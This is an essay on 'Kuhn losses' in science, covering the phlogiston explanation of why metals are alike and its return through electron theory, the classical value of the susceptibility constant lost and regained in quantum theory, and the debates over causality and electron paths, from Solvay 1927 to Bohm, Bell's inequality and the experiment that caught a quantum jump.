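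### Explanation or relabelling?

Phlogiston was supposed to be a common cause of the properties metals share, much as alcohol is the common cause of drunkenness from wine, beer and brandy. Someone who learns that all three drinks contain alcohol knows why they make people drunk, even without knowing how alcohol acts on the brain. A sceptic might instead compare phlogiston with the "sleep-inducing power" that Molière's doctor uses to explain why opium puts people to sleep. If "rich in phlogiston" only means "metallic or inflammable", the theory amounts to saying that metals are alike because they are metallic. The work with calxes partly answers this objection. Chemists could add charcoal to the calx of lead, tin, iron or copper, and each time the metallic properties appeared, whereas Molière's doctor had no such experiment to support his explanation.

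But chemists could not say how phlogiston makes a metal shine or bend. They also believed that sulphur, phosphorus and every other combustible contained it, so Blumenthal argues that it cannot explain what is special about metals, and he concludes that chemistry suffered no Kuhn loss here. A phlogistonist could have replied that sulphur is phlogiston joined to an acid, whereas a metal is phlogiston joined to an earth. This works only if phlogiston produces lustre only when it joins an earth, and chemists had no reason to believe that apart from the metals themselves. Electrical conductivity fitted the theory better. Priestley had found that charcoal conducts electricity, as metals do, and he suspected that phlogiston was responsible in both cases.

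Blumenthal's objection means the explanation was weaker than Kuhn suggested. The case still counts as a Kuhn loss, even if the explanation was false or incomplete, because chemists had accepted it and Lavoisier's followers gave it up without replacing it.

Lavoisier's theory explained the likeness of metals less well than phlogiston theory did, though some modern readers object that it did equally well. Phlogistonists said that a metal is a calx with phlogiston added, and Lavoisier could say that it is a calx with the oxygen removed. The two statements match closely as descriptions of what happens in the furnace, but not as explanations of why metals are alike. A cook who adds the same spice to several dishes can expect them to taste somewhat alike, but has no reason to expect this from leaving out the salt. In Lavoisier's system the calxes share an ingredient, oxygen, and the metals share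 none, so a chemist who reasons from ingredients should expect the calxes to be more alike than the metals, when in fact the metals are more alike. A strong attraction to oxygen does not distinguish the metals either, since phosphorus has one and gold does not.

The objectors are right that neither theory could predict how a particular metal would behave. Chemists could not use phlogiston to predict the colour of a metal's flame, or to explain why charcoal reduces iron ore but not alumina (aluminium oxide). In abandoning it, they lost a general account of why metals share properties.

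### Did the loss happen before chemistry was a science?

In *A Weakness in Kuhn's Regal Argument*, Verronen (1992) questioned whether phlogiston was ever a proper paradigm. If it was not, the loss would have come before chemistry became a science. Vihalemm can accept this and still count Stahl's theory as science because he distinguishes two meanings of "phlogiston". In the older tradition, which went back to alchemy and ancient philosophy, phlogiston was a bearer of qualities. In Stahl's theory it was an idealized object, like the point masses of mechanics, which no one expects to observe. Its meaning came from a reversible scheme in which removing phlogiston from a metal leaves a calx and putting it back restores the metal. Lavoisier continued this work with physical measurements of weight and volume. Vihalemm concludes that chemists lost explanatory power when they gave up quality-bearing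 principles, but lost no real scientific achievement in going from Stahl's theory to Lavoisier's.

He is right about the practical achievement, since smelters went on using charcoal and Lavoisier could explain why it worked. The separation of the two meanings is harder to accept. William Nicholson, an English chemist who insisted that exact work begins and ends with weighing, still wrote in his 1792 textbook that metals contain phlogiston united to a base. According to Blumenthal, Cavendish used the balance more accurately than Lavoisier did. So chemists who measured carefully were still explaining properties by phlogiston when Lavoisier's system reached them, and if their chemistry was already a science, as Vihalemm says, then the explanation was lost from a science.

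### Lavoisier's failures and a slow change of sides

Kuhn's reading also assumes that one system replaced another, and Chang thinks historians have made the replacement look quicker and better justified than it was. He points to several parts of Lavoisier's chemistry that failed.

Lavoisier believed that oxygen makes substances acidic, so he gave it a name meaning "acid-generator". He thus explained the likeness of acids by a shared ingredient, as Stahl had explained the likeness of metals. Muriatic acid, now called hydrochloric acid, yielded no oxygen, but he expected better techniques to extract some. He listed what he thought would be left after the oxygen was removed in his table as the "muriatic radical". The English chemist Humphry Davy later argued that the acid contains only hydrogen and chlorine, and his view prevailed.

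Lavoisier's theory of fire had similar trouble. He held that the heat of a flame comes from caloric, a weightless fluid stored in oxygen gas, which escapes when the oxygen condenses into a solid or liquid. But burning charcoal gives off heat although its product is a gas. Gunpowder burns without surrounding air, using oxygen already in solid form. Berthollet himself raised the gunpowder problem, and Lavoisier could answer it only by patching his theory.

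Chemists did not change sides all at once. Lavoisier's assistant Antoine François de Fourcroy recalled that Lavoisier had been alone in his opinion from 1777 to 1785. Chang lists 24 dissenters in three groups: those who never gave up phlogiston, those who compromised or stayed neutral, and younger chemists who opposed Lavoisier on new grounds. The list is slightly weaker evidence about the 1790s than it looks, because three of the 24, Pierre-Joseph Macquer, Torbern Bergman and Carl Wilhelm Scheele, died before Lavoisier's textbook appeared. But the other names refute the old story that only Priestley held out. In 1800 Joseph Banks, president of the Royal Society, advised the astronomer William Herschel to avoid the word "caloric" because the French system "already totters on its base".

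Chang has also used the episode to argue for maintaining rival scientific systems, though the philosopher Martin Kusch disputes the argument. According to Chang, many of Lavoisier's later critics did not want phlogiston back because chemists had gradually come to think of substances as building blocks that join and separate without losing their weight. In this chemistry, no ingredient has the role of giving properties to the others. The phlogiston explanation of metals' shared properties depended on such an ingredient, so it did not return when Lavoisier's theories of acids and caloric failed.

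In *A Revolution that never happened*, Klein (2015) disagrees with both Kuhn and Chang. She argues that phlogistonists and Lavoisier shared the building-block view. In 1718 the French chemist Étienne François Geoffroy published a table showing which substances displace others from compounds. He treated metals, which chemists then thought were compounds, the same way as acids, which they thought were relatively simple. Chemists could use the table without deciding what the ultimate elements were. On Klein's account, Lavoisier inherited this way of thinking, along with explanations by chemical affinity and the use of exact measurement. He also left most plant and animal substances, ores and stones outside his system. She therefore sees a change within one part of chemistry, not a revolution.

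Klein's evidence is strong against the idea that phlogiston chemists and Lavoisier's followers could not understand each other. It is weaker against the claim that chemistry lost an explanation. Even if chemists treated all ingredients as building blocks, phlogiston could explain why metals share properties, because it was an ingredient they all shared. Chemistry lost that explanation when Lavoisier's followers rejected phlogiston. If Klein is right, the example shows that a field can lose an explanation without a revolution, which is a problem for Kuhn's general account of when losses occur.

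### Electrons and the return of the question

The question persisted into the nineteenth century. In 1808 Davy studied a soft, metal-like mass that forms when mercury combines with a product of ammonia, and he considered whether all metals might contain hydrogen. Later chemists found no such ingredient. Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table of 1869 showed that the properties of elements recur in a pattern, but he could not explain why most of them are metals.

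An answer became possible after 1897, when the English physicist J. J. Thomson showed that cathode rays consist of particles much lighter than atoms, now called electrons. In 1900 the German physicist Paul Drude proposed that some of the electrons in a metal leave their atoms and move about like the molecules of a gas. An electric field pushes them along until they collide with something. If there are n free electrons in each unit of volume, with charge e and mass m, and the average time between collisions is τ, the conductivity is

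σ = ne²τ/m.

The same electrons carry heat, so metals that conduct electricity well should also conduct heat well. Experimenters had known since 1853 that the ratio of the two conductivities is about the same for all metals at a given temperature. Drude calculated nearly the right ratio, but partly because a mistake doubled his result.

Free electrons also explain lustre. Light makes them oscillate, and their motion sends the light back out of the metal. Metals reflect light this way up to a certain frequency, which increases with the number of free electrons and lies in the ultraviolet for most metals. These metals therefore reflect all visible colours and look silvery.

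Drude's theory conspicuously overestimated the heat capacity of metals. If free electrons took up heat as gas molecules do, one electron per atom would increase a metal's heat capacity by about half, but experimenters found almost no increase. In 1927 the German physicist Arnold Sommerfeld solved the problem with quantum mechanics. No two electrons can occupy the same state, so they fill the available states from the lowest energy upwards. At room temperature only about one electron in a hundred has enough energy to move into an empty state, and the rest cannot absorb heat. Sommerfeld's version also gave the correct ratio of the conductivities without Drude's mistake.

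Neither man could explain why diamond, which is full of electrons, is not a metal. Physicists explained this by calculating how electrons move as waves through a regular array of atoms. In 1928 the Swiss physicist Felix Bloch showed that a perfectly regular array would not obstruct the electrons, so resistance must come from vibrations and flaws in the array. The electrons' allowed energies form bands with gaps between them. In 1931 the British physicist Alan Wilson pointed out that electrons can carry a current if they partly fill a band, as in a metal, but not if they fill it completely and a wide gap separates it from the next, as in diamond. Bands also explain the colours of gold and copper, in which electrons absorb blue light by jumping from one band to another.

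Drude's theory came 111 years after Lavoisier's textbook, Sommerfeld's 138 years after it and Wilson's 142. Kuhn credited quantum mechanics with bringing such questions back into chemistry, but Drude, a physicist, had taken up the question of why metals share properties about 25 years earlier.

Some writers go further and identify phlogiston with electrons, because a metal gives up electrons to oxygen when it turns into a calx. But those electrons stay in the calx, and the oxygen adds its own, so the calx contains more electrons than the metal did. Metals are alike because some of their electrons can move freely through the solid. This depends on how the electrons are arranged, not on an extra ingredient like the one Stahl proposed.

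## A classical result lost and regained in quantum theory

Chemists waited more than a century for a new explanation of why metals are alike. Physicists lost a classical result about gases in 1921 and recovered it in 1926. The result is a single number, so one can check at each step what they had lost and recovered.

The number belongs to the theory of electric susceptibility, which measures how readily an electric field polarizes a gas. A molecule of hydrogen chloride is slightly positive at its hydrogen end and slightly negative at its chlorine end. The size of the separated charges multiplied by the distance between them is the molecule's dipole moment, μ. A field tends to turn the molecules into line, while their thermal motion keeps knocking them out of it. The susceptibility, χ, is the resulting dipole moment per unit volume divided by the strength of the field. The Langevin-Debye formula,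 which the Dutch physicist Peter Debye adapted in 1912 from Paul Langevin's theory of magnetism, gives it as

χ = N(α + μ²/3kT).

N is the number of molecules per unit volume, T the absolute temperature, and k Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The constant α, which does not depend on temperature, describes how far the field shifts the charges inside each molecule. The second term comes from the turning of the permanent dipoles. Van Vleck wrote it as NCμ²/kT, where classical physics gives C = 1/3.

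### Where the one-third comes from

A dipole at an angle θ to a field of strength E has energy −μE cos θ. At temperature T, the number of molecules pointing in a given direction is proportional to e^(μE cos θ/kT), which in a weak field is very nearly 1 + μE cos θ/kT. Each of them contributes μ cos θ along the field. If one multiplies the two expressions and averages over all directions, the first part vanishes, because cos θ is as often negative as positive. What remains is

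average moment along the field = (μ²E/kT) × average of cos²θ.

C is therefore the average of cos²θ over all directions. For any line in space, the squared cosines of its angles with three perpendicular axes add up to 1. If no axis is special, each squared cosine averages 1/3. The integral ½∫cos²θ sin θ dθ from 0 to π gives the same value.

The argument requires only that all directions are equally likely when the field is off. It doesn't depend on the molecule's shape, its mass or the way its parts move, so almost any classical model leads to the same C. Van Vleck pointed out one serious gap, which is that the formula fails for a realistic atom. A classical electron can fall towards the nucleus without limit, which makes the average over its possible energies infinite.

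### Four values of one constant

The old quantum theory kept Newton's mechanics but allowed only some of the motions it permits. In 1921 the physicist Wolfgang Pauli applied the theory to a gas of rotating dumbbell-shaped molecules. A molecule's angular momentum could only be lħ, where l is 1, 2, 3 and so on and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, so the theory excluded molecules that did not rotate. The component of the angular momentum along the field could only be mħ, where m is also a whole number, no larger than l.

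To see why this changed C, consider a molecule that rotates much too fast for the field to stop it. Averaged over a rotation,

average of cos θ = (μEI/2L²)(3cos²β − 1),

where I is the molecule's moment of inertia, L its angular momentum and β the angle between its axis of rotation and the field. If the axis lies along the field, the dipole tilts slightly towards the field. If the axis is at right angles to the field, the dipole turns most slowly while it points against the field, so it spends more time that way. In classical physics the axes point equally in all directions, cos²β averages 1/3, and the two effects cancel exactly. The fast molecules contribute nothing, and the polarization comes entirely from the few with too little energy to turn full circle.

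Pauli's theory had no such slow molecules. Its fast molecules could have only certain tilts, given by cos β = m/l, and Pauli measured these tilts from the direction of the field even when the field was off. The two effects no longer cancelled, and he found C = 1.54. The choice of direction was arbitrary, as Van Vleck later complained, but the theory needed it because, as Midwinter and Janssen point out, permanent dipoles would have contributed nothing to the susceptibility if the axes had pointed equally in all directions.

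In *The Quantum Theory of the Dielectric Constant of Hydrogen Chloride*, the American chemist Linus Pauling (1926) repeated the calculation with half quanta (l = 1/2, 3/2, 5/2 and so on) because new experiments on such molecules supported these values. In the slowest state, l is 1/2 and m is either 1/2 or −1/2, so cos²β is 1 for every molecule in that state. At high temperatures C came to 4.57, almost 14 times the classical value and further from it than the earlier result.

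In 1928 Van Vleck set out the constant's history in a table for chemists, along with the dipole moment of hydrogen chloride implied by each theory. The moments are in debyes, the usual unit for molecules. The last column here is a check on his figures.

| Theory, with Van Vleck's date | C | Moment in his table | Moment expected from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical, 1912 | 1/3 | 1.034 | 1.034 |
| Whole quanta, 1921 | 1.54 | 0.481 | 0.481 |
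| Half quanta, 1925 | 4.57 | 0.332 | 0.279 |
| Quantum mechanics, 1926 | 1/3 | 1.034 | 1.034 |

Experimenters find the size of the second term from how the susceptibility changes with temperature. This gives them the product Cμ² but neither factor separately, so a larger C implies a smaller μ, in proportion to 1/√C. This rule reproduces Pauli's moment, since 1.034 × √(0.333/1.54) is 0.481. For half quanta it gives 0.279, but Van Vleck printed 0.332.

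The mismatch is probably not a misprint, because Van Vleck seems to have paired the constant 4.57 with a moment that Pauling had calculated from smaller values of C. In Pauling's theory C depends on temperature, and 4.57 is only the limit it approaches when the gas is hot. Pauling reported that Pauli's approximation was not valid in cases of practical interest, so he tabulated C for a range of temperatures and used those values to interpret measurements on real gases. For hydrogen chloride he obtained a moment of 0.3316. By the square-root rule this corresponds to a C of about 3.2, which is plausible for a gas well short of the limit.

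The date of 1925 is also odd, because the *Physical Review* received Pauling's paper in February 1926. Midwinter and Janssen suggest that Van Vleck chose the earlier year because Pauling was still using the old theory. A simpler possible explanation is that Pauling had already submitted a shorter paper with the same title to the National Academy of Sciences, dated 14 December 1925.

### How quantum mechanics restored it

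Van Vleck read Pauling's manuscript in April 1926 as an editor of the *Physical Review*. About a month later he saw one by David Dennison that contained what he needed to redo the calculation in the new quantum mechanics. He sent a note to *Nature*, whose editors asked him to shorten it. By the time it appeared in August, three other papers had reported the same result. Pauli wrote one of them with Lucy Mensing, a young German physicist who had already worked out how the new theory treats rotating molecules.

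Two changes brought back the one-third. The new theory allows a state with no rotation, l = 0, and it sets the square of the angular momentum at l(l + 1)ħ² instead of l²ħ². Take l = 1, for which m can be −1, 0 or 1. The average of m² is 2/3 and l(l + 1) is 2, so the average of cos²β is 1/3, as in classical physics. The same holds for every other rotating state. All of them cancel, and only the molecules with l = 0 contribute. Mensing and Pauli's result for C is

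C = 1 / [3σ Σ(2l + 1)e^(−σl(l+1))], with σ = ħ²/2IkT,

where the sum runs over l = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At high temperatures the sum approaches 1/σ and C approaches 1/3. For hydrogen chloride it is already within two per cent of that at room temperature.

These papers dealt only with dumbbell-shaped molecules. In 1927 Van Vleck proved that the value holds for a broad class of molecules and does not depend on the direction in which the tilts are measured. His proof extended the recovered result to realistic molecules, to which the classical derivation had not applied.

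### Why nobody was alarmed

Pauli had stated in 1921, without any sign of concern, that the numerical factor C now depended on the model. A wrong C was hard to detect because it led to a different dipole moment, for which nobody had an independent value. Pauli did propose a test using infrared spectra, which give the distance between the two nuclei. The charges in the dipole can hardly be further apart than the nuclei, so physicists would have to reject the classical formula if it required a greater distance.

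C. T. Zahn carried out the test in 1924. The nuclei of hydrogen chloride are about 1.27 × 10⁻⁸ centimetres apart, which allows a moment of up to about 6.1 debyes. Zahn found that this limit was 6 times the classical moment and 13 times Pauli's, so it ruled out neither value. Pauling even found some evidence for the old quantum theory. When he applied his version of the theory to Zahn's data, the values for α agreed better with measured refractive indices than the classical ones did. The experiments Van Vleck cited in 1932 suggest that reliable data favouring 1/3 became available only after quantum mechanics had restored that value.

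There was, however, a theoretical reason to doubt both results. Physicists expected quantum formulas to merge with classical ones at high temperatures, where the steps between energy levels are small compared with the thermal energy. Pauli's constant did not approach the classical value, and Pauling's moved away from it, rising from about 1.6 in a very cold gas to 4.57 in a hot one. Van Vleck later made this his main argument against both calculations. He could have used it against Pauli's in 1921, because it required no new measurements.

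The neglect arose largely because physicists were concentrating on atomic spectra, which had earned the old quantum theory its reputation. Van Vleck wrote in 1928 that chemists tend to picture the physicist as "so entranced in spectral lines that he closes his eyes to other phenomena". Midwinter and Janssen observe that this description had fitted Van Vleck himself a few years earlier.

Physicists discovered another failure of the old theory only after they had replaced it. *The influence of a magnetic field on the dielectric constant* (Pauling 1927), submitted in September 1926, showed that the old theory predicted a large change in the dielectric constant of hydrogen chloride in a strong magnetic field. Experimenters found no such effect. According to Van Vleck, the old theory implied that a field of only a few gauss would make C negative.

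### The loss that physicists did notice

The old quantum theory also lost the classical explanation of dispersion, the way a material's refractive index varies with the frequency of light. The index usually rises with frequency, which is why a prism bends blue light more than red, but it falls near the frequencies that the material absorbs. Nineteenth-century physicists explained this by treating the electrons in matter as charges on springs, each with a natural frequency near which it absorbs light and makes the index fall.

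In Niels Bohr's model of the atom, electrons circle the nucleus instead of being held by springs, and an atom absorbs light when an electron jumps between orbits. The frequency of the light differs from the frequency of the orbit. In hydrogen's lowest orbit, the electron circles the nucleus 6.6 × 10¹⁵ times per second, but the lowest frequency the atom absorbs from that state is 2.5 × 10¹⁵ cycles per second. When Arnold Sommerfeld, Debye and Clinton Davisson adapted the classical theory to Bohr's atom between 1915 and 1917, their formulas predicted the disturbance at the orbital frequencies, but experimenters did not find it there.

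The theory's supporters tended to overlook the error, but Bohr raised it early on. In 1922 Paul Epstein concluded that the foundations of the theory must be wrong. Rudolf Ladenburg had by then proposed a formula that used the absorption frequencies. Hendrik Kramers, Bohr's assistant in Copenhagen, generalized it and gave it a theoretical basis. He started from the classical formula for an orbiting electron, replaced orbital frequencies with the frequencies of jumps, and made matching substitutions elsewhere, so that the result agreed with classical physics for very large orbits. According to *On the verge of Umdeutung in Minnesota* (Duncan and Janssen, 2007), the physicist John Slater recalled that Kramers had the formula around Christmas 1923. Kramers published it in 1924.

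Kramers restored the right frequencies without bringing back the classical theory's electrons on springs. This was an improvement, because the classical theory had trouble explaining the strength of dispersion. In some cases the data seemed to imply only one electron on a spring for every 50,000 atoms. Ladenburg interpreted the low figures as counts of jumps, which are low because few atoms are in the state from which a given jump starts.

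In 1925 Werner Heisenberg, who had worked on dispersion with Kramers, applied the same kind of substitution to the laws of mechanics, and quantum mechanics grew out of the result. The trouble with susceptibilities did not contribute to that discovery and only later became an argument for the new theory.

### A loss or a correction?

Someone might object that giving up C = 1/3 was not a loss in 1921, since no experiment had confirmed it. Classical physics had made other general predictions that turned out to be false. For instance, it implied that the rotation of gas molecules takes up the same share of heat at every temperature, which measurements on cold hydrogen had already disproved. A physicist reading Pauli's paper could reasonably have thought that quantum theory was correcting another classical mistake.

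The objection is right about what physicists knew at the time. But they had given up an accepted classical result for values that were wrong, which was a loss whether or not anyone could tell. They recognized the loss only after they had recovered the result, when they had a better theory and better measurements. A 1924 list of the old quantum theory's defects would probably have included dispersion but not susceptibilities. Results that never return are even harder to identify, because nobody has the later theory that would show they were right.

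In 1963, a year after *Structure* came out, Kuhn interviewed Van Vleck, his former teacher, for an archive on the history of quantum physics. Van Vleck told him about the return of the one-third. He said the old theory's values had been "wonderful nonsense" and that their correction was one of the strong arguments for quantum mechanics. To the best of Midwinter and Janssen's knowledge, Kuhn never used the case as an example.

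## Quantum mechanics and the question of what happens between measurements

Quantum mechanics restored the classical value for susceptibilities in 1926, but not the classical way of explaining things. Physicists had expected a good theory to describe where things are and how they move from one moment to the next. They had also expected it to give a cause for every individual outcome, so that identical starting conditions always lead to identical results. By the early 1930s most of them had given up both demands.

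Hendrik Lorentz defended the two demands in October 1927 at the fifth Solvay conference in Brussels, where leading physicists debated the new theory. *Quantum Theory at the Crossroads*, by Bacciagaluppi and Valentini, includes a translation of the proceedings. Lorentz said he thought of an electron as a particle with a definite place at each instant. If it entered an atom and came out again, he reasoned, it must have followed some line through the atom. He accepted that experimenters might not be able to trace this line, but he asked, "Must one necessarily elevate indeterminism to a principle?"

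Physicists after Newton mostly stopped asking what caused gravity. Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg went further and argued that the old questions about atoms no longer had meaning.

### Heisenberg gives up the orbit

Nobody had observed the electron orbits in Bohr's model of the atom. In *On the quantum reinterpretation of kinematical and mechanical relationships*, Heisenberg (1925) objected that the rules for calculating spectra relied on the electron's position and period of revolution, which seemed unobservable even in principle. He might have tolerated this if the rules had worked, but they failed for atoms with several electrons and even for hydrogen in crossed electric and magnetic fields. He therefore proposed a mechanics that would contain only relations between observable quantities, such as the frequencies of the light that atoms emit.

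The picture of a moving electron drops out at one step in his calculation. A classical orbit, number n, is a sum of simple vibrations,

x(t) = Σ X_α(n) e^(iαω(n)t),

and adding them up gives the electron's position at any time t. Heisenberg replaced each vibration with a term for a jump between two states, X(n, n−α) e^(iω(n, n−α)t). Because each term involves a pair of states, he saw no unique way to add the terms up into a position. He kept the whole collection of terms instead and worked out how to multiply one collection by another. Under his rule, x times y need not equal y times x. He then found that a vibrating particle of frequency ν has energies (n + ½)hν, where h is Planck's constant, so the half quanta that earlier theorists had inserted to fit the data now followed from the theory.

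Historians disagree about how much Heisenberg's appeal to observability mattered. *Between classical and quantum* calls it a "red herring" and recalls that Einstein rebuked Heisenberg for it, on the grounds that a theory determines what can be observed. According to *On the verge of Umdeutung in Minnesota*, Heisenberg was targeting electron orbits, which were already causing trouble, rather than unobservable quantities in general. This reading better fits the opening of his paper, which lists the failures of the old rules. On this reading, physicists in 1925 had good reasons to drop Bohr's orbits but did not yet have a reason to deny that electrons follow paths of any kind.

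### Born gives up the cause

Max Born, Heisenberg's senior colleague in Göttingen, came to the second demand by asking what happens when an electron hits an atom. In *On the quantum mechanics of collision processes*, Born (1926) used the wave equation that Erwin Schrödinger had published earlier that year and represented the incoming electron by a plane wave. The atom scatters this wave in many directions, with an amplitude Φ for each. But a detector finds a whole electron in one direction.

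Born concluded that Φ determines the probability of each direction, and he added in a footnote that the probability is proportional to the square of Φ. If an electron could leave in only two directions, with amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8, it would take the first in 36 per cent of collisions and the second in 64 per cent.

Schrödinger's equation determines how the wave develops, but the theory does not determine which direction a particular electron takes. Born considered whether atoms might have undiscovered properties that determine the outcome in each case. His calculation did not rule them out, but he knew of no evidence for any and wrote, "I myself tend to abandon determinism in the atomic world." Einstein replied in a letter of 4 December 1926, quoted in *Indeterminism and Undecidability* (2020), that he was convinced God does not play dice.

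### Why Bohr thought the questions had lost their sense

Bohr (1928), in *The Quantum Postulate and the Recent Development of Atomic Theory*, tried to replace Born's inclination with an argument. He started from the fact that nobody can observe an atom without letting it interact with an instrument. In classical physics, an experimenter can make this interaction as weak as necessary, but in atomic physics Planck's constant sets a minimum. The experimenter must therefore disturb a process to follow it in space and time. But a physicist can apply causal laws only to a system in a well-defined state, which requires leaving it undisturbed. Bohr concluded that description in space and time and the claim of causality, which classical physics had combined, are "complementary but exclusive".

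He supported this with a property of waves. To make a wave packet of length Δx, one has to combine waves with a range of wavelengths, and wavelength corresponds to momentum. The ranges satisfy, roughly,

Δx Δp ≈ h.

For an electron inside an atom, Δx is about 10⁻¹⁰ metres. Dividing h by this length and by the electron's mass gives a spread in speed of about 7,000 kilometres per second, which is three times the electron's speed in Bohr's model of hydrogen. The idea of an orbit is of little use when the speed is this uncertain.

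Electrons seem to leave visible paths in a cloud chamber, a container of vapour in which droplets form where a particle has passed. In *Relativity and Quantum Theory*, Weigert (2023) recounts Heisenberg's answer that observers see only separate droplets, each much larger than an electron. The droplets give a series of rough positions, from which nobody can obtain an exact position and velocity.

These arguments show that experimenters cannot trace an electron's path. Concluding that it has no path requires the further premise that a quantity has no meaning if nobody can measure it. Many physicists accepted this premise because Einstein had apparently reasoned the same way in 1905, when he asked how anyone could establish that two distant events happen at the same time. Einstein did not accept it for electrons.

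### The objections of Einstein and Schrödinger

At the Solvay conference, Einstein described electrons passing through a tiny hole in a screen towards a curved photographic film. Behind the hole, the wave spreads evenly over the film, but each electron makes a single spot. If the wave is a complete description of one electron, then before the spot appears, the electron is no more at one place than at another. When the spot appears, something must immediately stop the rest of the wave from producing a second spot elsewhere. Einstein thought this would be a peculiar action at a distance. He preferred the view that the wave describes a large number of electrons and leaves out where each one is.

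Born and Heisenberg held that an atom is always in one of its stationary states and jumps from one to another at random. Schrödinger objected to these jumps. In his report to the conference, he said that this view still faced great difficulties and that "either all changes in nature are discontinuous or not a single one". He wanted a continuous wave to describe everything that happens in the atom. But he could not offer the kind of picture Lorentz had asked for, because the wave for two electrons needs six dimensions and the wave for three needs nine.

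Neither Einstein nor Bohr changed his mind. In 1935 Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen described two particles whose properties are linked, so that a physicist who measures one can predict the result for the other, however far away it is. They argued that the distant particle must already have had the property, since nothing had disturbed it, and that quantum mechanics was therefore incomplete. Bohr rejected the argument, and most physicists thought he had answered it.

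### A theory in which particles have paths

At the Solvay conference, the French physicist Louis de Broglie had also presented a theory that met both of Lorentz's demands. He proposed that an electron is always a particle with a definite position and that a wave guides it. Bacciagaluppi and Valentini count nine pages of discussion after his report and find the theory discussed on 15 of the 42 pages of general discussion, although later historians claimed that the conference hardly discussed it. Wolfgang Pauli objected that the theory could not handle certain collisions, and de Broglie soon gave it up.

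In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that seemed to rule out every theory of this kind. In suitable units, measuring a particle's spin along the x-axis, the y-axis or the line halfway between them always gives +1 or −1. Quantum mechanics represents the halfway measurement by (X + Y)/√2, so the average results obey the same formula. Von Neumann assumed that if hidden properties fixed the result of each measurement, those individual results would obey it too. But if X and Y are each +1 or −1, then (X + Y)/√2 is 0 or ±1.41, never the ±1 that experimenters find. On his assumption, therefore, no such hidden properties could exist.

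The assumption was weak because measuring spin along three directions takes three different arrangements of the apparatus, and nobody can use them all at once on one particle. The averages over many particles must add up, but the results for each particle need not. The German philosopher Grete Hermann pointed this out in 1935, but few physicists noticed. The Northern Irish physicist John Bell made the same point in a 1966 paper.

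By then the American physicist David Bohm had produced a working counterexample. In 1952 he published a theory that is essentially de Broglie's, although he had arrived at it independently. Its wave ψ obeys Schrödinger's equation, and a particle of mass m has velocity

v = (ħ/m) Im(∇ψ/ψ),

where ħ is h divided by 2π and Im takes the imaginary part. This is the guidance equation. It makes the velocity proportional to how quickly the phase of the wave changes from place to place. For a plane wave with momentum p, it gives v = p/m, as in Newton's mechanics. De Broglie had used this form, while Bohm wrote his theory in terms of acceleration.

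Physicists could calculate an electron's whole path if they knew the wave and the electron's exact starting position. They do not know the position, so they have to use probabilities. If the starting positions of many electrons follow Born's rule, the guidance equation ensures that their later positions do too, and the theory then predicts the same results as ordinary quantum mechanics. In the two-slit experiment, each electron goes through one slit, but the wave passes through both and steers the electrons into bands.

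The paths are often unlike classical ones. In the lowest state of hydrogen, the wave has the same phase everywhere, so the electron stands still. For several particles, the wave exists in the many-dimensional space that had troubled Schrödinger, and each particle's velocity depends on where all the others are at that moment, however far away they are. De Broglie remarked in 1927 that this would be hard to reconcile with relativity, and physicists still find it hard.

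### Bell's theorem in numbers

Bell studied Bohm's theory and asked whether every theory that reproduces quantum mechanics must contain such influences between distant particles, a question he answered in 1964. In 1969 John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt put his result into a form better suited to experiments, now called the CHSH inequality after their initials.

A source sends one photon of a pair to each of two distant laboratories. Each laboratory sets a polarizer to one of two angles and records the result as +1 or −1. Suppose that each photon carries whatever determines its result, and that the setting in one laboratory has no effect in the other. Then the first photon has definite results A and A′ for its two possible settings, and the second has B and B′. These satisfy

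AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′).

B and B′ are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is 0 and the other is +2 or −2. The whole expression is therefore +2 or −2 for every pair. The laboratories can measure only one of the four products on each pair, but if they choose their settings at random, they can find the average of each product over many pairs. Combining the averages in the same way gives a number S that cannot exceed 2.

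For suitably prepared photons, quantum mechanics predicts that the average product is cos 2θ, where θ is the angle between the two polarizers. Let the first laboratory use 0° and 45°, and the second 22.5° and −22.5°. Three of the four combinations differ by 22.5°, and for these the average is cos 45°, or 0.707. The remaining one, 45° and −22.5°, differs by 67.5°, which gives cos 135°, or −0.707. Therefore

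S = 0.707 + 0.707 + 0.707 − (−0.707) = 2.83.

Experiments agree with quantum mechanics. In 1982 Alain Aspect's group in France measured 2.70 with pairs of photons. Critics could still suppose that the detected photons were not representative of the rest, or that some signal had passed between the two sides. In 2015 a group in Delft ruled out both possibilities in a single experiment with electrons in diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart. They measured 2.42, with an uncertainty of 0.20 because they had only 245 pairs. Two groups working with photons soon confirmed the violation with much larger samples.

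Determinism is compatible with these experiments, although people often say they refuted it. Bohm's theory is deterministic and also gives 2.83, because in it a setting in one laboratory can affect a particle in the other. Giving up determinism does not allow a local theory to reach 2.83. If each result is random, with probabilities that depend only on the local setting and on what the photons carried from the source, one can replace A, A′, B and B′ by averages between −1 and +1, and the expression still cannot exceed 2.

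The experiments therefore exclude theories in which nothing done in one laboratory affects the other, provided that each measurement has a single result and that the settings are independent of the photons' properties. *From Einstein's Theorem to Bell's Theorem* concludes that physicists must choose between nonlocality and extreme subjectivism, but there are other options. Bacciagaluppi and Valentini note that the theorem does not apply if causes can act backwards in time, or if every possible result occurs in a different world, as the American physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957. The theorem also does not apply if a common cause in the past fixed both the photons' properties and the experimenters' choices, though few physicists find this plausible.

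Einstein wanted each measurement result to have a local cause. Under the usual assumptions, no theory can provide such causes, so his version of the question rested on a false belief about nature. Lorentz asked only whether determinism might hold at a deeper level, and that remains possible.

### Following a quantum jump

Schrödinger's objection to jumps also remained relevant long after he raised it. Experimenters first saw single atoms jump in 1986. *To catch and reverse a quantum jump mid-flight* (Minev, Mundhada and colleagues, 2018; published in *Nature* in 2019) reported an experiment at Yale that followed a jump as it took place.

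The experiment used a superconducting circuit that behaves like an atom with three energy levels, called ground, bright and dark. Microwaves drove the circuit from the ground level to the bright one about once every microsecond, and each return from the bright level registered as a click. A much weaker drive took the circuit to the dark level on average once every 220 microseconds. The clicks then stopped, because the circuit could not reach the bright level from the dark one. The team could therefore detect a jump to the dark level without measuring that level directly.

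The controller waited for a click and then for a set period of silence, after which it switched off the drives and measured the state of the circuit. After less than 2 microseconds of silence, the circuit was nearly always in the ground level, and after more than 10 it was nearly always in the dark level. In between, its state changed smoothly from one to the other, passing the halfway point at 3.95 microseconds. A suitable pulse at that point returned the circuit to the ground level 83.1 per cent of the time, but pulses at random times did not work.

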